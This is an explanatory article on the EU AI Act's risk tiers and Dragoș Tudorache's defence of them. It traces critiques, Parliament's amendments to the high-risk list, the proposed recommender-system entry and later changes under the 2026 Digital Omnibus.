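# Dragoș Tudorache on the EU AI Act's risk tiers and its list of high-risk systems

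## The AI Act's risk tiers and Tudorache's case for them, 2021–2022

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It is risk-based, meaning that a firm's legal duties depend on how much harm a use of AI could do. Most uses carry no new duties and a few are illegal. Most of the text deals with the "high-risk" systems in between, which a firm may sell only if they meet requirements on matters such as documentation, data, human oversight and transparency. Those requirements do not yet apply. In July 2026 the EU published an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) and other sources call the Digital Omnibus on AI. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a briefing for the transport sector, reports that the law moved the start of the high-risk duties to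 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian lawyer and former interior minister, led the European Parliament's work on the Act with the social democrat Brando Benifei. He sat with the liberal Renew Europe group and chaired Parliament's special committee on AI, set up in 2020. He gave a full defence of the Act's design in a public conversation with Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS published the transcript as *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*. A notice of the same title from Romanians of DC (2022) dates the event to 19 September 2022.

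The Act was still a draft then, and Tudorache was one negotiator among many. Only the European Commission can propose an EU law. Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the member-state governments, then each work out a position on the Commission's text. In Parliament, a rapporteur drafts that position and has to find a majority for it among the political groups, first in committee and then in the full chamber. Rapporteurs and the Council's presidency then settle a single text with the Commission in closed negotiations called trilogues. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), its official summary of the proposal, describes Parliament and the Council as "on an equal footing". The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission* notes that if the resulting law is a regulation, it applies directly across the EU. In September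 2022, Tudorache hoped to have Parliament's position by the end of the year, but Parliament did not vote on it until June 2023.

### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The text under discussion was the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)*, dated 21 April 2021. The Commission explained it with a drawing of a four-layer pyramid.

| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
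|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Harmful subliminal manipulation; social scoring by public authorities; live biometric identification by police in public places | A ban, with exceptions for police in cases such as missing children or an imminent attack |
| High risk | Scoring exams, sorting job applicants, checking travel documents, AI in robot-assisted surgery | Sale permitted once the system meets the requirements |
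| Limited risk | Chatbots, emotion recognition, deepfakes | A duty to tell people what they are dealing with |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | No new duties; voluntary codes of conduct |

Under Article 6, an AI system could qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first applied to a system that was itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if existing product-safety law required an outside body to check the product before sale. The second applied to any system with a use listed in Annex III, which covered sensitive uses under eight headings, including education, employment, law enforcement and border control. Every system with a listed use was high-risk. The legal scholar Gil Gasiola points out in *Rebuilding the pyramid* that a firm could not contest the label by showing that its own system was harmless.

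Most of the duties fell on the provider, the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Before sale it had to:

- run a process for finding and reducing risks, and keep it going for the life of the system;
- use training and test data that were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", a standard few real datasets could meet;
- write technical documentation, and build in automatic logs of what the system does;
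- give users instructions that cover accuracy and known risks;
- design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it.

The provider then had to put the system through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, affix the CE mark and, for an Annex III use, register the system in an EU database. After sale, it had to monitor the system and report serious incidents. Fines could reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and €30 million or 6 percent for breaches of the bans or the data rules. The organisation using the system (the "user" in 2021, the "deployer" in the final Act) had fewer duties, which were to follow the instructions, monitor the system's performance and keep the logs.

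The EU already used much of this apparatus for goods such as toys and lifts, including conformity assessments, CE marks, market surveillance authorities and harmonised standards. A manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard, which is a published European standard, counts as compliant with the law behind it. The new step was to apply this apparatus to harms that product law had never dealt with, such as wrongly turning someone down for a job.

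### Tudorache's argument

Tudorache's first reaction was favourable but wary. In Science|Business' *EU's artificial intelligence rules must not block innovation* (2021), published two weeks after the proposal, he welcomed a "differentiated system" in place of a single rule for everything, and said he would ultimately judge it by the burden it placed on companies. He pictured a developer who needed a lawyer to find out whether the product was legal. Later that year, in TU Delft's *EU sets the standard for "human-centred" AI*, he asked for clear technical standards that start-ups could work from. By the time he spoke at CSIS, he had developed these concerns into a fairly complete case for the tiers.

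He began with the base of the pyramid, saying that about "80 to 90 percent of all AI" would escape regulation because the law should cover only AI that affects individuals' rights or safety. The percentage deserves some caution because Tudorache introduced it with "let's say" and cited no count, and Parliament's summary of the proposal has only the phrase "the vast majority". Data protection and consumer rules still apply to AI systems in every tier.

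In Tudorache's account, a system's purpose determines its risk tier. Suppose one company writes some general code, another trains it on data and sells it for screening loan applicants, and a bank buys it. The company that wrote the code has put nothing on the market that affects anyone and is "regulation free". Liability starts with the company that gave the code a risky purpose. The proposal already worked much like this. Under Article 28, anyone who changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system, or substantially modified it, took over the provider's duties, and the original provider no longer had them. The final Act departs from this principle in one respect, by putting duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models, which have no single purpose. Gil Gasiola treats those duties as a separate regime alongside the risk tiers.

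Tudorache acknowledged that the text was "a bit of a hybrid". The Commission had started from its tradition of sector-by-sector product-safety laws, then moved towards horizontal rules, which apply across all sectors. He thought horizontal, risk-based rules were "the right way of regulating at this stage", and said blending the two approaches made the negotiations harder.

He also defended listing the high-risk uses in an annex. Lawmakers can take years to amend an article of an EU law, whereas the Commission could add to Annex III by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Tudorache said this would allow "constant adaptation" to the technology, and he wanted developers and users' representatives involved when the list changed. But Article 7 let the Commission add uses only under the eight existing headings,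 so a dangerous use in any other area would have needed a new law. Any use it added also had to pose at least as great a risk as those already listed.

Tudorache preferred self-assessment, in which the provider verifies that its system meets the requirements. He said that using a certification body "means an additional burden", and he wanted AI to power the economy, not slow it down. Others in Parliament wanted outside assessment because it gives a stronger guarantee. The proposal's rules for Annex III largely matched his preference, with seven of the eight headings relying on the provider's own checks. Biometric systems needed an outside body unless the provider had fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. AI in regulated products followed the assessment rules in the laws governing those products.

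The obvious weakness of self-assessment is that the party checking the system also wants to sell it. The proposal included fines and documentation that authorities could demand later to compensate, but those tools mostly work after a system is in use, so they do less for the first people it harms. A firm's size is also a poor guide to the damage its software can do, since a three-person company can sell a hiring tool to hundreds of employers. That weakens the best argument for the lighter check, Allen's point that a start-up with three employees is not an aircraft manufacturer. The Commission seems to have seen the weakness of self-assessment, since Article 43 let it move Annex III systems to outside assessment later if self-assessment proved inadequate.

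Tudorache wanted to ease the burden on small firms through regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which a company develops and tests a system with the regulator before selling it. He said the Commission's draft had included them as "a bit of an afterthought", and he wanted them at national, regional and city level. A firm unsure whether its credit-scoring software posed a risk might learn in a sandbox that it had to go through the full compliance procedure. He called this scaling up. A firm in a high-risk sector might discover that its product fell below the threshold, and scale down.

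Scaling down fits badly with the 2021 draft Tudorache was defending, under which a listed use was high-risk whatever a test showed. A regulator in a sandbox could have told a firm that its use was not on the list, but could not have exempted a listed use because it was harmless. His account assumed some test of actual risk, like the one Parliament and the Council later wrote into Article 6. He also described the sandbox as "free of risk of error", although Article 53 left participants liable for any harm they caused to third parties.

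Tudorache worried throughout about enforcement. The Commission wanted national authorities to apply the Act, but he feared they would interpret it in 27 different ways, as he thought had happened with the EU's data protection regulation. He proposed a central European office instead. His case for the tiers depends on consistent enforcement more than it may appear, because tiers make duties predictable only if a German and a French regulator put the same system in the same tier.

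### Industrial AI and the rusted part

At CSIS, Allen gave the example of a company that makes generic computer-vision software, a second company that adapts it to spot industrial parts too rusted to stay in use, and a factory or power plant that buys the result. Allen guessed that the second company was the one to regulate. Tudorache agreed in principle, but said that in this case none of the three would be regulated. This was "industrial AI", and he was "fighting to introduce such a filter in the text" to keep it outside the Act. He reasoned that software for detecting rust uses no personal data and does not affect individuals' interests. Allen suggested another reason, that industrial production already has its own safety rules, and Tudorache replied, "Absolutely."

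These are different arguments, as a change to the example shows. If the rusted part were a high-pressure steam pipe and the software passed it as sound, the pipe could burst and badly burn a worker. The error would have injured an individual even though the system held no personal data. Tudorache had accepted minutes earlier that the pyramid was about human safety as well as human rights, so the absence of personal data can't be what takes a system out of the Act.

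The Commission's draft defined safety components to include those whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", and Annex III covered safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. A rust detector that decides which pipes stay in service at a power plant could plausibly have counted as one, but a detector that sorts scrap metal would not have. Because the draft already kept such harmless uses out of the high-risk category, a general exemption for industrial AI would mainly have affected dangerous ones.

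Allen's reason is stronger. If machinery law already makes manufacturers prevent such accidents, a second set of checks may add cost and little safety. That depends on whether machinery law covers the ways AI fails, such as poor training data or errors that nobody can trace afterwards.

The EU has since moved in this direction for machinery. Under the 2026 Omnibus, the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* quotes the reason given in the recitals, that "it is appropriate to move to a sectoral approach". AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* describes a mechanism that lets the Commission limit the Act in several other product sectors where sector law already has equivalent rules. The reasoning resembles what Allen and Tudorache agreed on in 2022, but the resemblance doesn't show that their conversation influenced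 it. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) interprets the change as stopping short of deregulation, since AI safeguards are to follow under the Machinery Regulation.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, are less reassured, because the Commission has until August 2028 to write those safeguards. They imagine a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The brake never engages, and no record exists to show why. The AI Act's logging duty addresses the lack of a record. Whether a carve-out for industrial AI is safe depends on whether the sector rules contain an equivalent duty, which is still an open question for machinery.

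### Criticism of the pyramid

Gil Gasiola of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology published his critique of the final Act in August 2025. He argues that if the tier determines the duties, every AI system must belong to exactly one tier, and that the pyramid does not achieve this. The "limited risk" layer isn't really a tier, because its transparency duties apply to any system that meets the conditions, including high-risk ones. A chatbot that interviews job applicants, for example, would have to satisfy both sets of rules. He proposes replacing the pyramid with a decision diagram, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads each system to a single result.

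That criticism concerns only the drawing, and Tudorache could have conceded it without much harm to his case. Gil Gasiola's point about the bottom layer is more serious. A system is classed as minimal risk because no list mentions it, and nobody has to examine whether it is safe. If a firm finds that its unlisted system poses a serious danger, the Act offers no way to move it to a higher tier. Gil Gasiola calls this "a significant loophole". The legal test was whether a system appeared on a list. Tudorache described the base of the pyramid as AI that does not affect the interests of individuals, which is accurate only as far as the lists are complete.

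Other legal scholars doubt that the Act is truly risk-based. They argue that risk-based regulation should weigh a system's possible harms against its possible benefits, using evidence and considering the particular case. The 2021 draft gave the Commission a long list of factors to consider before adding a use to Annex III, including the severity of the harm, how easily it could be reversed and how far people depended on the outcome. The list omitted benefits, which the final Act added as one factor among many. By contrast, EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer justify a risk by a larger benefit, which matters when an opaque diagnostic system is more accurate than one that doctors can follow. Fixed categories also cover trivial tools, such as software that finds duplicate entries in a file of job applications, which falls within a high-risk area but endangers nobody. Raposo (2026),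 in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, still finds the demands on high-risk systems excessive and thinks the Omnibus only provided more time.

Some critics find the lists too short and others find them too blunt, and Tudorache's side has a reasonable reply to each. The Act's disputed definition of AI is very broad. Imposing the full duties on everything within it would have been hard to square with the EU's own principle of proportionality, and Gil Gasiola accepts that some system of tiers was needed for this reason. Weighing risks case by case would either let the firm with the most to gain decide how dangerous its product is, or make every developer wait for a regulator's ruling, which would be hardest on the small firms Tudorache worried about. A fixed list is cruder, but a developer can read it before writing any code. Tudorache made a similar point when he said that "the precision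 of the norm" would help firms to innovate, though he thought sandboxes probably mattered more.

The reply is good for uses that are already listed. For other uses, it depends on Annex III being updated, and the 2021 draft gave the Commission less room to update it than Tudorache's account implied.

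## Calls for rights-based or broader rules, and his answers, 2022–2023

Some critics thought that risk categories were the wrong basis for protecting people, and updating Annex III more often would not have satisfied them. The digital-rights organisation Access Now made their case in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, published in February 2021, two months before the Commission published its proposal.

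### The rights-based objection

A company that assesses risk asks how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and what preventing it would cost. Access Now accepted this as a way for a firm to manage its own operations, but not as a way to decide how far to respect other people's rights, which "cannot be put in a balance with companies' interests". People have the same right not to suffer discrimination whether the software behind a decision is in a high risk tier or a low one.

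Access Now gave the example of software that guesses a person's gender from their face. Such software is widespread and is seen as trivial, but it systematically misclassifies trans people. Under a tiered law, nobody has to examine such a system unless lawmakers have already listed it. Access Now wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that anyone developing or deploying an AI system, in any sector, would first have to show through a human rights impact assessment that it violated no rights. It also wanted to ban some uses outright, such as biometric mass surveillance, because it thought no safeguard could make them acceptable.

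Product-safety law deals with a manufacturer, a buyer and a product that ought to work safely, but the buyer of hiring software is the employer. The applicant whom the software ranks last did not choose it and may never learn that it exists. In November 2021, 114 organisations signed *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), a statement led by EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups. They complained that the proposal gave people in the applicant's position no individual rights and no means of redress. They added that a provider cannot foresee every effect of its system, since much of the danger comes from how the customer uses it.

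The signatories also objected to leaving questions such as bias to the European standards organisations, which they described as opaque private bodies dominated by industry. A paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *Lessons from Europe's Artificial Intelligence Act*, explains that standards are a poor fit for such questions because, while lawmakers can set a maximum exposure time for a hazardous chemical, human rights law is "far less amenable to quantification".

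The tiers never graded the rights themselves, which is a good reply to the first half of the objection. An employer who discriminates with software breaks equality law whether or not the software is listed. Access Now itself quoted a statement by the EU's data protection authorities that people's rights hold "regardless of the level of the risks", while a firm's compliance work can be "scalable and proportionate". On that view, a law could grade firms' duties and leave rights uniform. But a rejected applicant can't invoke equality law if she doesn't know that software ranked her. The reply works only if people can find out what happened and complain, and the 2021 draft gave people in her position no way to do either.

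Once the proposal was out, the campaigners focused on amending it. In August 2021, Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission's adoption consultation on the AI Act* called it "a workable framework" that needed significant changes. EDRi's statement still described the risk-based approach as "dysfunctional", but its nine goals were amendments to the Commission's text. Parliament could adopt much of what the campaigners wanted without giving up the tiers. Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta are among the campaigners who never dropped the original argument. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, they still maintain that moving away from the rights-based model of EU data protection law weakened the Act.

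### How widely to define AI

Other critics wanted broader rules. This demand was separate from the call for rights-based rules, because a law can cover a great deal of software and still sort it by risk. The Act's definition of AI determines which systems the tiers apply to, so even the bans don't cover a system that falls outside it.

Tudorache at first favoured a broad definition of AI. On 11 May 2022 he and Benifei presented their draft report to the two lead committees. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*, he told members that a narrow definition "would leave gaps" and allow the use of AI without oversight. He also rejected arguments, which he attributed mainly to the Council, for excluding certain types of AI. The campaigners also wanted a broad definition, which Access Now had listed among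 the coalition's aims.

By September he sounded more like a mediator. In the CSIS conversation he described one camp that wanted a catch-all definition of AI, because the precise lists of banned and high-risk uses would limit what the law covered in practice. The other camp wanted a narrow definition so that companies could predict whether the law applied to them. He reported criticism that the Commission's version came close to defining software in general. He preferred to stay as close as possible to the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, so that the EU and its partners would converge.

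These statements are compatible in their wording. The OECD definition covered any machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. It named no technique, so it excluded none. But his reason had changed from closing gaps in protection to agreeing with other governments, and the political meaning had changed too. When Parliament's negotiators settled on similar wording in March 2023, Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* described it as the narrower option, closer to what conservative groups wanted. Tudorache may have changed his mind or simply followed the majority he needed, and his public remarks fit either explanation.

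The final Act is narrower in a way that bears on his warning. It covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and Recital 12 excludes programs that only execute rules written by people. If a welfare office used a points formula written by its staff to choose which claimants to investigate, the formula could treat people as unfairly as a trained model would, but it would probably fall outside the Act. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had proposed avoiding such gaps by keeping the definition broad and letting the EU's AI Office tailor the rules to each sector.

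### The plenary debate of 13 June 2023

Parliament debated its position the day before the vote. In the transcript, European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), Tudorache opens with the question he said he had heard most often, whether it was too early to regulate AI. He thought it was not, and said that relying on companies to regulate themselves "is not enough to safeguard our citizens". After discussing the OECD-aligned definition of AI, sandboxes and enforcement, he said that the negotiators had worked "first and foremost" to protect and strengthen citizens' rights. He was most categorical about bans, saying "We don't want predictive policing in the European Union, full stop."

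That sentence makes no trade-off between benefits and harms, and Access Now could have written it. But it concerned the top risk tier, where the two sides already agreed, and their dispute was about all the tiers below it.

Several speakers raised the question of rights-based or broader rules. Kim Van Sparrentak, for the Greens, was proud of the right to an explanation and the compulsory human rights check before anyone deployed a risky system. Francesca Donato, an Italian member who belonged to no political group, said the risk-based approach left some areas uncovered, though she credited the rapporteurs with many improvements. The harshest criticism came from The Left, which Agence Europe identified as the only group not to support the text in committee. Kateřina Konečná argued that using AI to select job applicants or dismiss workers was always high-risk, and objected that Parliament's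 text would not always treat it that way. Her colleague Cornelia Ernst wanted to ban all facial recognition, including searches of recorded footage.

Tudorache answered none of them in his closing speech, which covered international cooperation and preparing workers for change. He gave no direct reply to the rights-based objection in either of his speeches, in the CSIS conversation, or in Agence Europe's coverage of the committee debates of May and June 2022. In October 2023 Access Now's open letter, *European Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections*, addressed him and Benifei by name. He seems not to have answered it publicly.

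Tudorache's silence doesn't amount to opposition, since Benifei had already listed the new rights and Tudorache said he would try not to repeat him. His remarks at CSIS also imply an answer. He described a system's effect on people's rights as deciding its tier, which would mean the tiers were already a way of protecting rights. The weakness of this answer is that someone has to know in advance which systems affect rights, and Access Now chose the gender example because people had got that wrong.

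### What Parliament added

EDRi's coalition asked for a fundamental rights impact assessment in 2021, and EDRi (2022) pointed to a Dutch model for public authorities. Benifei took up the idea in May 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reported that his social democratic group and several others supported it by the end of June, and Benifei called it "a crucial point that is missing" from the proposal. The groups agreed in March 2023 that every organisation using a high-risk system would have to carry out an assessment, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote*. Under Parliament's version, a deployer that could find no way to mitigate the risks was not to use the system.

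The final Act dropped that last rule and limited the duty to "a narrow class of deployers" (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Article 27 covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens applicants with AI does not have to make an assessment. Mantelero (2025) found that work to implement the duty was "still underway" and asked for a standard model. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the duty along with the other high-risk rules.

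EDRi's coalition had asked for a right to complain and a right to an explanation, as had Parliament's legal affairs committee, where Karen Melchior, from Tudorache's liberal group, worked on the file. Both rights stayed in the final Act. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, whereas Parliament's version covered only individuals and groups of individuals. The authority has to take complaints into account, but EDRi had wanted it to investigate each one. Article 86 lets someone seriously affected by a decision ask the deployer what part the AI system played in it, but only if the system has a high-risk use listed in Annex III other than critical infrastructure.

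Parliament wanted a set of general principles to apply to all AI systems, whatever their risk tier. The principles included human oversight, transparency, fairness and privacy, and came from the rapporteurs' own office, according to Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*. They conceded little to the rights-based camp, because operators had only to "make every effort" to follow them, and Euractiv noted that the article was not meant to create new obligations. In the final Act, the principles appear in a recital as non-binding guidance.

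Tudorache asked colleagues in May 2022 to support a ban on predictive policing. The social democrats and Greens pushed hardest for a ban on facial recognition, while the conservative European People's Party wanted exceptions for missing children, terrorism and serious crime. Euractiv reported that in the April 2023 deal, the conservatives accepted limits on searching recorded footage in return for dropping a proposed ban on AI that monitors private communications. The final negotiations weakened most of the resulting restrictions.

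| Practice | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification in public places | Full ban | Ban on police use, with exceptions |
| Biometric identification from recordings | Ban, except for serious crimes with a judge's approval | High-risk; police generally need authorisation |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban in work and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
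| Predictive policing | Ban on systems using profiling, location or past offences | Ban on predicting a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality traits |
| Sorting people by biometric data | Ban for sensitive traits, including gender | Ban for fewer traits, without gender |
| Untargeted collection of facial images | Ban | Ban |

Parliament did not go as far on migration as campaigners wanted. EDRi's *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft report* (2022) had asked for bans on AI lie detectors and on profiling migrants, and Parliament's list included neither as such. EDRi still described Parliament's position as "in many ways a win for fundamental rights" in Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act*.

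A later case supported the coalition's complaint about rigid lists. The coalition had warned in 2021 that the Commission could add uses to the high-risk list but not to the list of bans. In 2026, when members of the European Parliament wanted to ban apps that create fake nude images, they had to amend the Act itself, through the Omnibus.

### Rights inside a product-safety law

Tudorache had called the text a hybrid and treated this mainly as a complication for the negotiators. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2022) saw a deeper problem, warning that the draft, a "legal medley" of product safety and fundamental rights, could fail if it ignored the structural differences between the two. The later journal version, Almada and Petit (2025), repeats the warning and traces the difficulties partly to institutional path dependence, the tendency of institutions to keep working as they did before.

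In the hiring example, product-safety law and equality law can lead to different results. Under product-safety law, a provider has to reduce its software's risks to an acceptable level, and a tool that wrongly rejects a few good applicants in a thousand might pass. But each rejection is a separate question under equality law, and treating most people well is no defence against a discrimination claim. Parliament's additions help a rejected applicant pursue that question by letting her demand an explanation. If she complains under the Act, however, her complaint goes to an authority whose main tools are correcting products and taking them off the market. It can't give her the job or compensate her, so she still has to go to court under other laws.

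In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) reject the common view that the EU's rules on AI are fundamentally rights-driven. On their reading, Parliament added some rights to a law built for other purposes, so it makes little sense to judge the result as a failed bill of rights. Their description of the Act is fair, but it doesn't address Access Now's objection to building the law that way.

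The additions address the second half of the objection better than the first. They give the person being judged some standing, which product law did not. But the right to an explanation applies only to systems listed in Annex III. Someone misjudged by an unlisted system can still complain to the authority, though the system's provider has probably done nothing the Act forbids unless the system breaks a ban or a transparency duty.

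## The longer high-risk list and the proposal on recommender systems, 2022–2023

Parliament also tried to protect people from unlisted systems by lengthening the list in Annex III. The changes began with Tudorache and Benifei's draft report (2022), dated 20 April. The political groups then bargained over the annex for a year. The version adopted on 14 June, published in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), differs a good deal from what the two rapporteurs had proposed.

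### The rapporteurs' draft

Tudorache and Benifei wrote that their draft contained "the points on which the co-Rapporteurs could easily agree". Its additions are therefore the best evidence of which uses Tudorache himself wanted on the list, although the two gave their reasons jointly.

They wanted to list systems that significantly affect a child's personal development, because children are "a particularly vulnerable category". They also added systems that parties, candidates or public authorities use to influence voters, and systems that count ballots. These systems could affect how democracy functions "by influencing a large number of citizens". Two more entries covered eligibility for health and life insurance and the triage of emergency patients.

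The boldest additions were deepfakes of real people and software that writes complex text which a reader would wrongly take for human work, "such as news articles, opinion articles, novels, scripts, and scientific articles". Most of Annex III describes settings in which someone could lose something, such as a job or a claim for asylum. The text entry described a kind of output, so the rapporteurs had to create a ninth heading for it, "Other applications". OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months later. On a literal reading, the entry would have made ChatGPT high-risk whether it was writing news reports or children's stories.

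When the rapporteurs presented the draft in committee, Tudorache defended its wide scope in general terms. According to Agence Europe, he also said that vendors of general-purpose systems "need not worry" about a regulatory burden, which is hard to reconcile with the entry on text. Axel Voss, of the European People's Party, wanted the law to focus on autonomous systems and warned against hindering AI's development. In the draft, the rapporteurs had tried to answer such worries by writing that high-risk systems were not "to be seen as undesirable" and that compliance would make them more likely to succeed on the European market. The second claim may be true of hospital software, where buyers want assurance, but it is less convincing for a free product whose users never see the compliance documents.

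### What Parliament kept

None of the uses below had an entry of its own on the Commission's list of 2021.

| Use | Rapporteurs' draft, April 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing voters | Listed if used by or for parties, candidates or public authorities | Listed whoever uses it, except for campaign logistics | Listed on similar terms |
| Counting ballots | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
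| Systems affecting children's development | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Human-seeming text and deepfakes | Listed | Not listed; transparency duties | Not listed; transparency duties |
| Health and life insurance | Listed | Listed | Listed for risk assessment and pricing |
| Triage of emergency patients | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Monitoring students during exams | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
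| Identifying people in border control | Not listed | Listed | Listed, except for checking travel documents |
| Forecasting migration | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Recommending posts on very large social media platforms | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |

The "Other applications" heading disappeared, although the adopted introduction to the annex still refers to "points 1 to 8a", apparently a leftover. Parliament widened the entry on voters in one respect, closing a gap in the draft that would have let a lobby group working on its own account use the same software as a party without any high-risk duties.

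Parliament also rewrote some of the Commission's entries. It widened the entry on public benefits to include housing, electricity, heating and internet access. In credit scoring, it removed an exemption for small providers that built a system for their own use, but added one for detecting fraud. The Commission had listed all software that allocates tasks to workers. Parliament kept only software that does so based on a person's behaviour or traits, so a program that gives each delivery to the nearest courier would probably not have counted as high-risk. Parliament also removed police tools for detecting deepfakes from the list and moved predictive policing to the list of banned practices.

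Exam monitoring is an example of a well-chosen entry. Marcel Kolaja, a Green member who handled the file for the culture and education committee, warned that software trained mostly on light-skinned faces may mistake a darker-skinned student's hand for a dark object and report the student for cheating, according to IEU Monitoring. The high-risk duties suit this problem well because a provider that has to check whether its training data are representative has a fair chance of finding the fault before an exam, and a person who can overrule the software may catch it afterwards.

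The two lead committees adopted the whole text on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, as reported in Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The full chamber adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. These majorities are weak evidence of support for any single entry, since members were voting on a negotiated package.

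### The recommender provision

The entry on recommender systems, the software that chooses or ranks what users see, was not in the rapporteurs' draft. Agence Europe reported that the groups had added it in the last weeks of their talks.

Accounts of its origin differ. Euractiv reported in April 2023 that "centre-left lawmakers" had obtained it, while Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU's AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions*, credits Green lawmakers with proposing it. Both could be right if the Greens proposed it and the social democrats helped secure it. Neither account credits Tudorache's liberals.

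Tudorache most likely accepted the recommender entry as part of the deal. A Parliament official told Euractiv that all groups would have to support the compromise without tabling alternatives, though the European People's Party kept some freedom on biometric identification. Around the committee vote, Tudorache commented on the Act as a whole, calling it very likely the most important legislation of the term. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, he predicted that it would "set the tone worldwide". He may have welcomed the recommender entry, but he doesn't appear to have argued for it in public, and it would be wrong to call it his idea.

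The European Parliament limited the entry to "social media platforms that have been designated as very large online platforms", and to systems used "to recommend to the recipient of the service user-generated content". Much of the press coverage suggested a broader scope. Euractiv and Agence Europe described the entry as covering the recommender systems of very large online platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Finyear's *EU lawmakers vote for tougher AI rules* named Meta and Twitter as companies that would be covered. Amazon's product suggestions would not have been covered, since its shop is a very large platform but not a social network.

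Parliament argued in a new recital, 40b, that these platforms can strongly influence online safety, public opinion and elections because so many people use them. It placed the entry under Annex III's heading for justice and democratic processes, next to the one on influencing voters. The voter entry covered systems intended to sway votes, but social media companies generally intend their feeds to hold people's attention. It therefore would not have covered a feed that affected an election by promoting whatever makes people angry.

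### What would have changed for Instagram's feed

The EU already had a law for such platforms, the Digital Services Act. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, lists the extra duties that law places on very large services. These services must assess and reduce the systemic risks they generate, submit to annual independent audits, open internal data to vetted researchers and offer at least one way of recommending content that doesn't rely on profiling.

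Suppose a 15-year-old lingers over a dieting video on Instagram, and the feed then shows her dozens more. Under the Digital Services Act, Meta has to consider whether its service exposes minors to this kind of harm and take measures against it. An auditor then examines what Meta did. Meta can largely choose the remedy, such as changing the ranking, limiting repeated topics or giving parents better controls.

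High-risk status would have added duties covering how Meta builds the feed. Before putting the ranking system into service, Meta would have had to check its training data for bias, set up logs and human oversight, and write technical documentation. Parliament wanted that documentation to include a clear description of the system's "main optimisation goal or goals". If Meta had written that the feed maximised viewing time, investigators could have used that record to connect the dieting videos to a design decision. The Commission can already demand an explanation of a recommender system under the Digital Services Act, but an explanation written after a scandal is less useful than documentation written beforehand.

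Other high-risk duties fit a feed badly. The accuracy requirement makes sense for software that marks exams, where a wrong mark is the harm. But when a feed correctly predicts that the girl will watch another dieting video, its accuracy contributes to the harm. Human oversight is also difficult because nobody can review billions of rankings a day, although engineers could still switch a feature off. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, and platforms adjust their feeds constantly.

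High-risk status would not have brought stricter outside checks either. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems. The Digital Services Act requires independent auditors, though Olaizola Rosenblat points out that the platforms select them. Parliament's text also set lower fines, up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover for breaches of the data and transparency requirements and 2 percent for most others, compared with 6 percent under the Digital Services Act.

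### Overlap and a growing list

Parliament anticipated the complaint that it was regulating the same feeds twice. In recital 40b, it argued that the two laws would complement each other and that meeting the AI Act's requirements should help platforms meet their wider duties on systemic risk. It also wanted the authorities responsible for the Digital Services Act to enforce the new entry, which would have spared platforms a second regulator. Platforms would still have had to produce a second set of documents. Meta, for example, both develops and uses its feed, so Parliament's text would have required it to write a fundamental rights impact assessment as well as the systemic risk assessment, which already covers fundamental rights.

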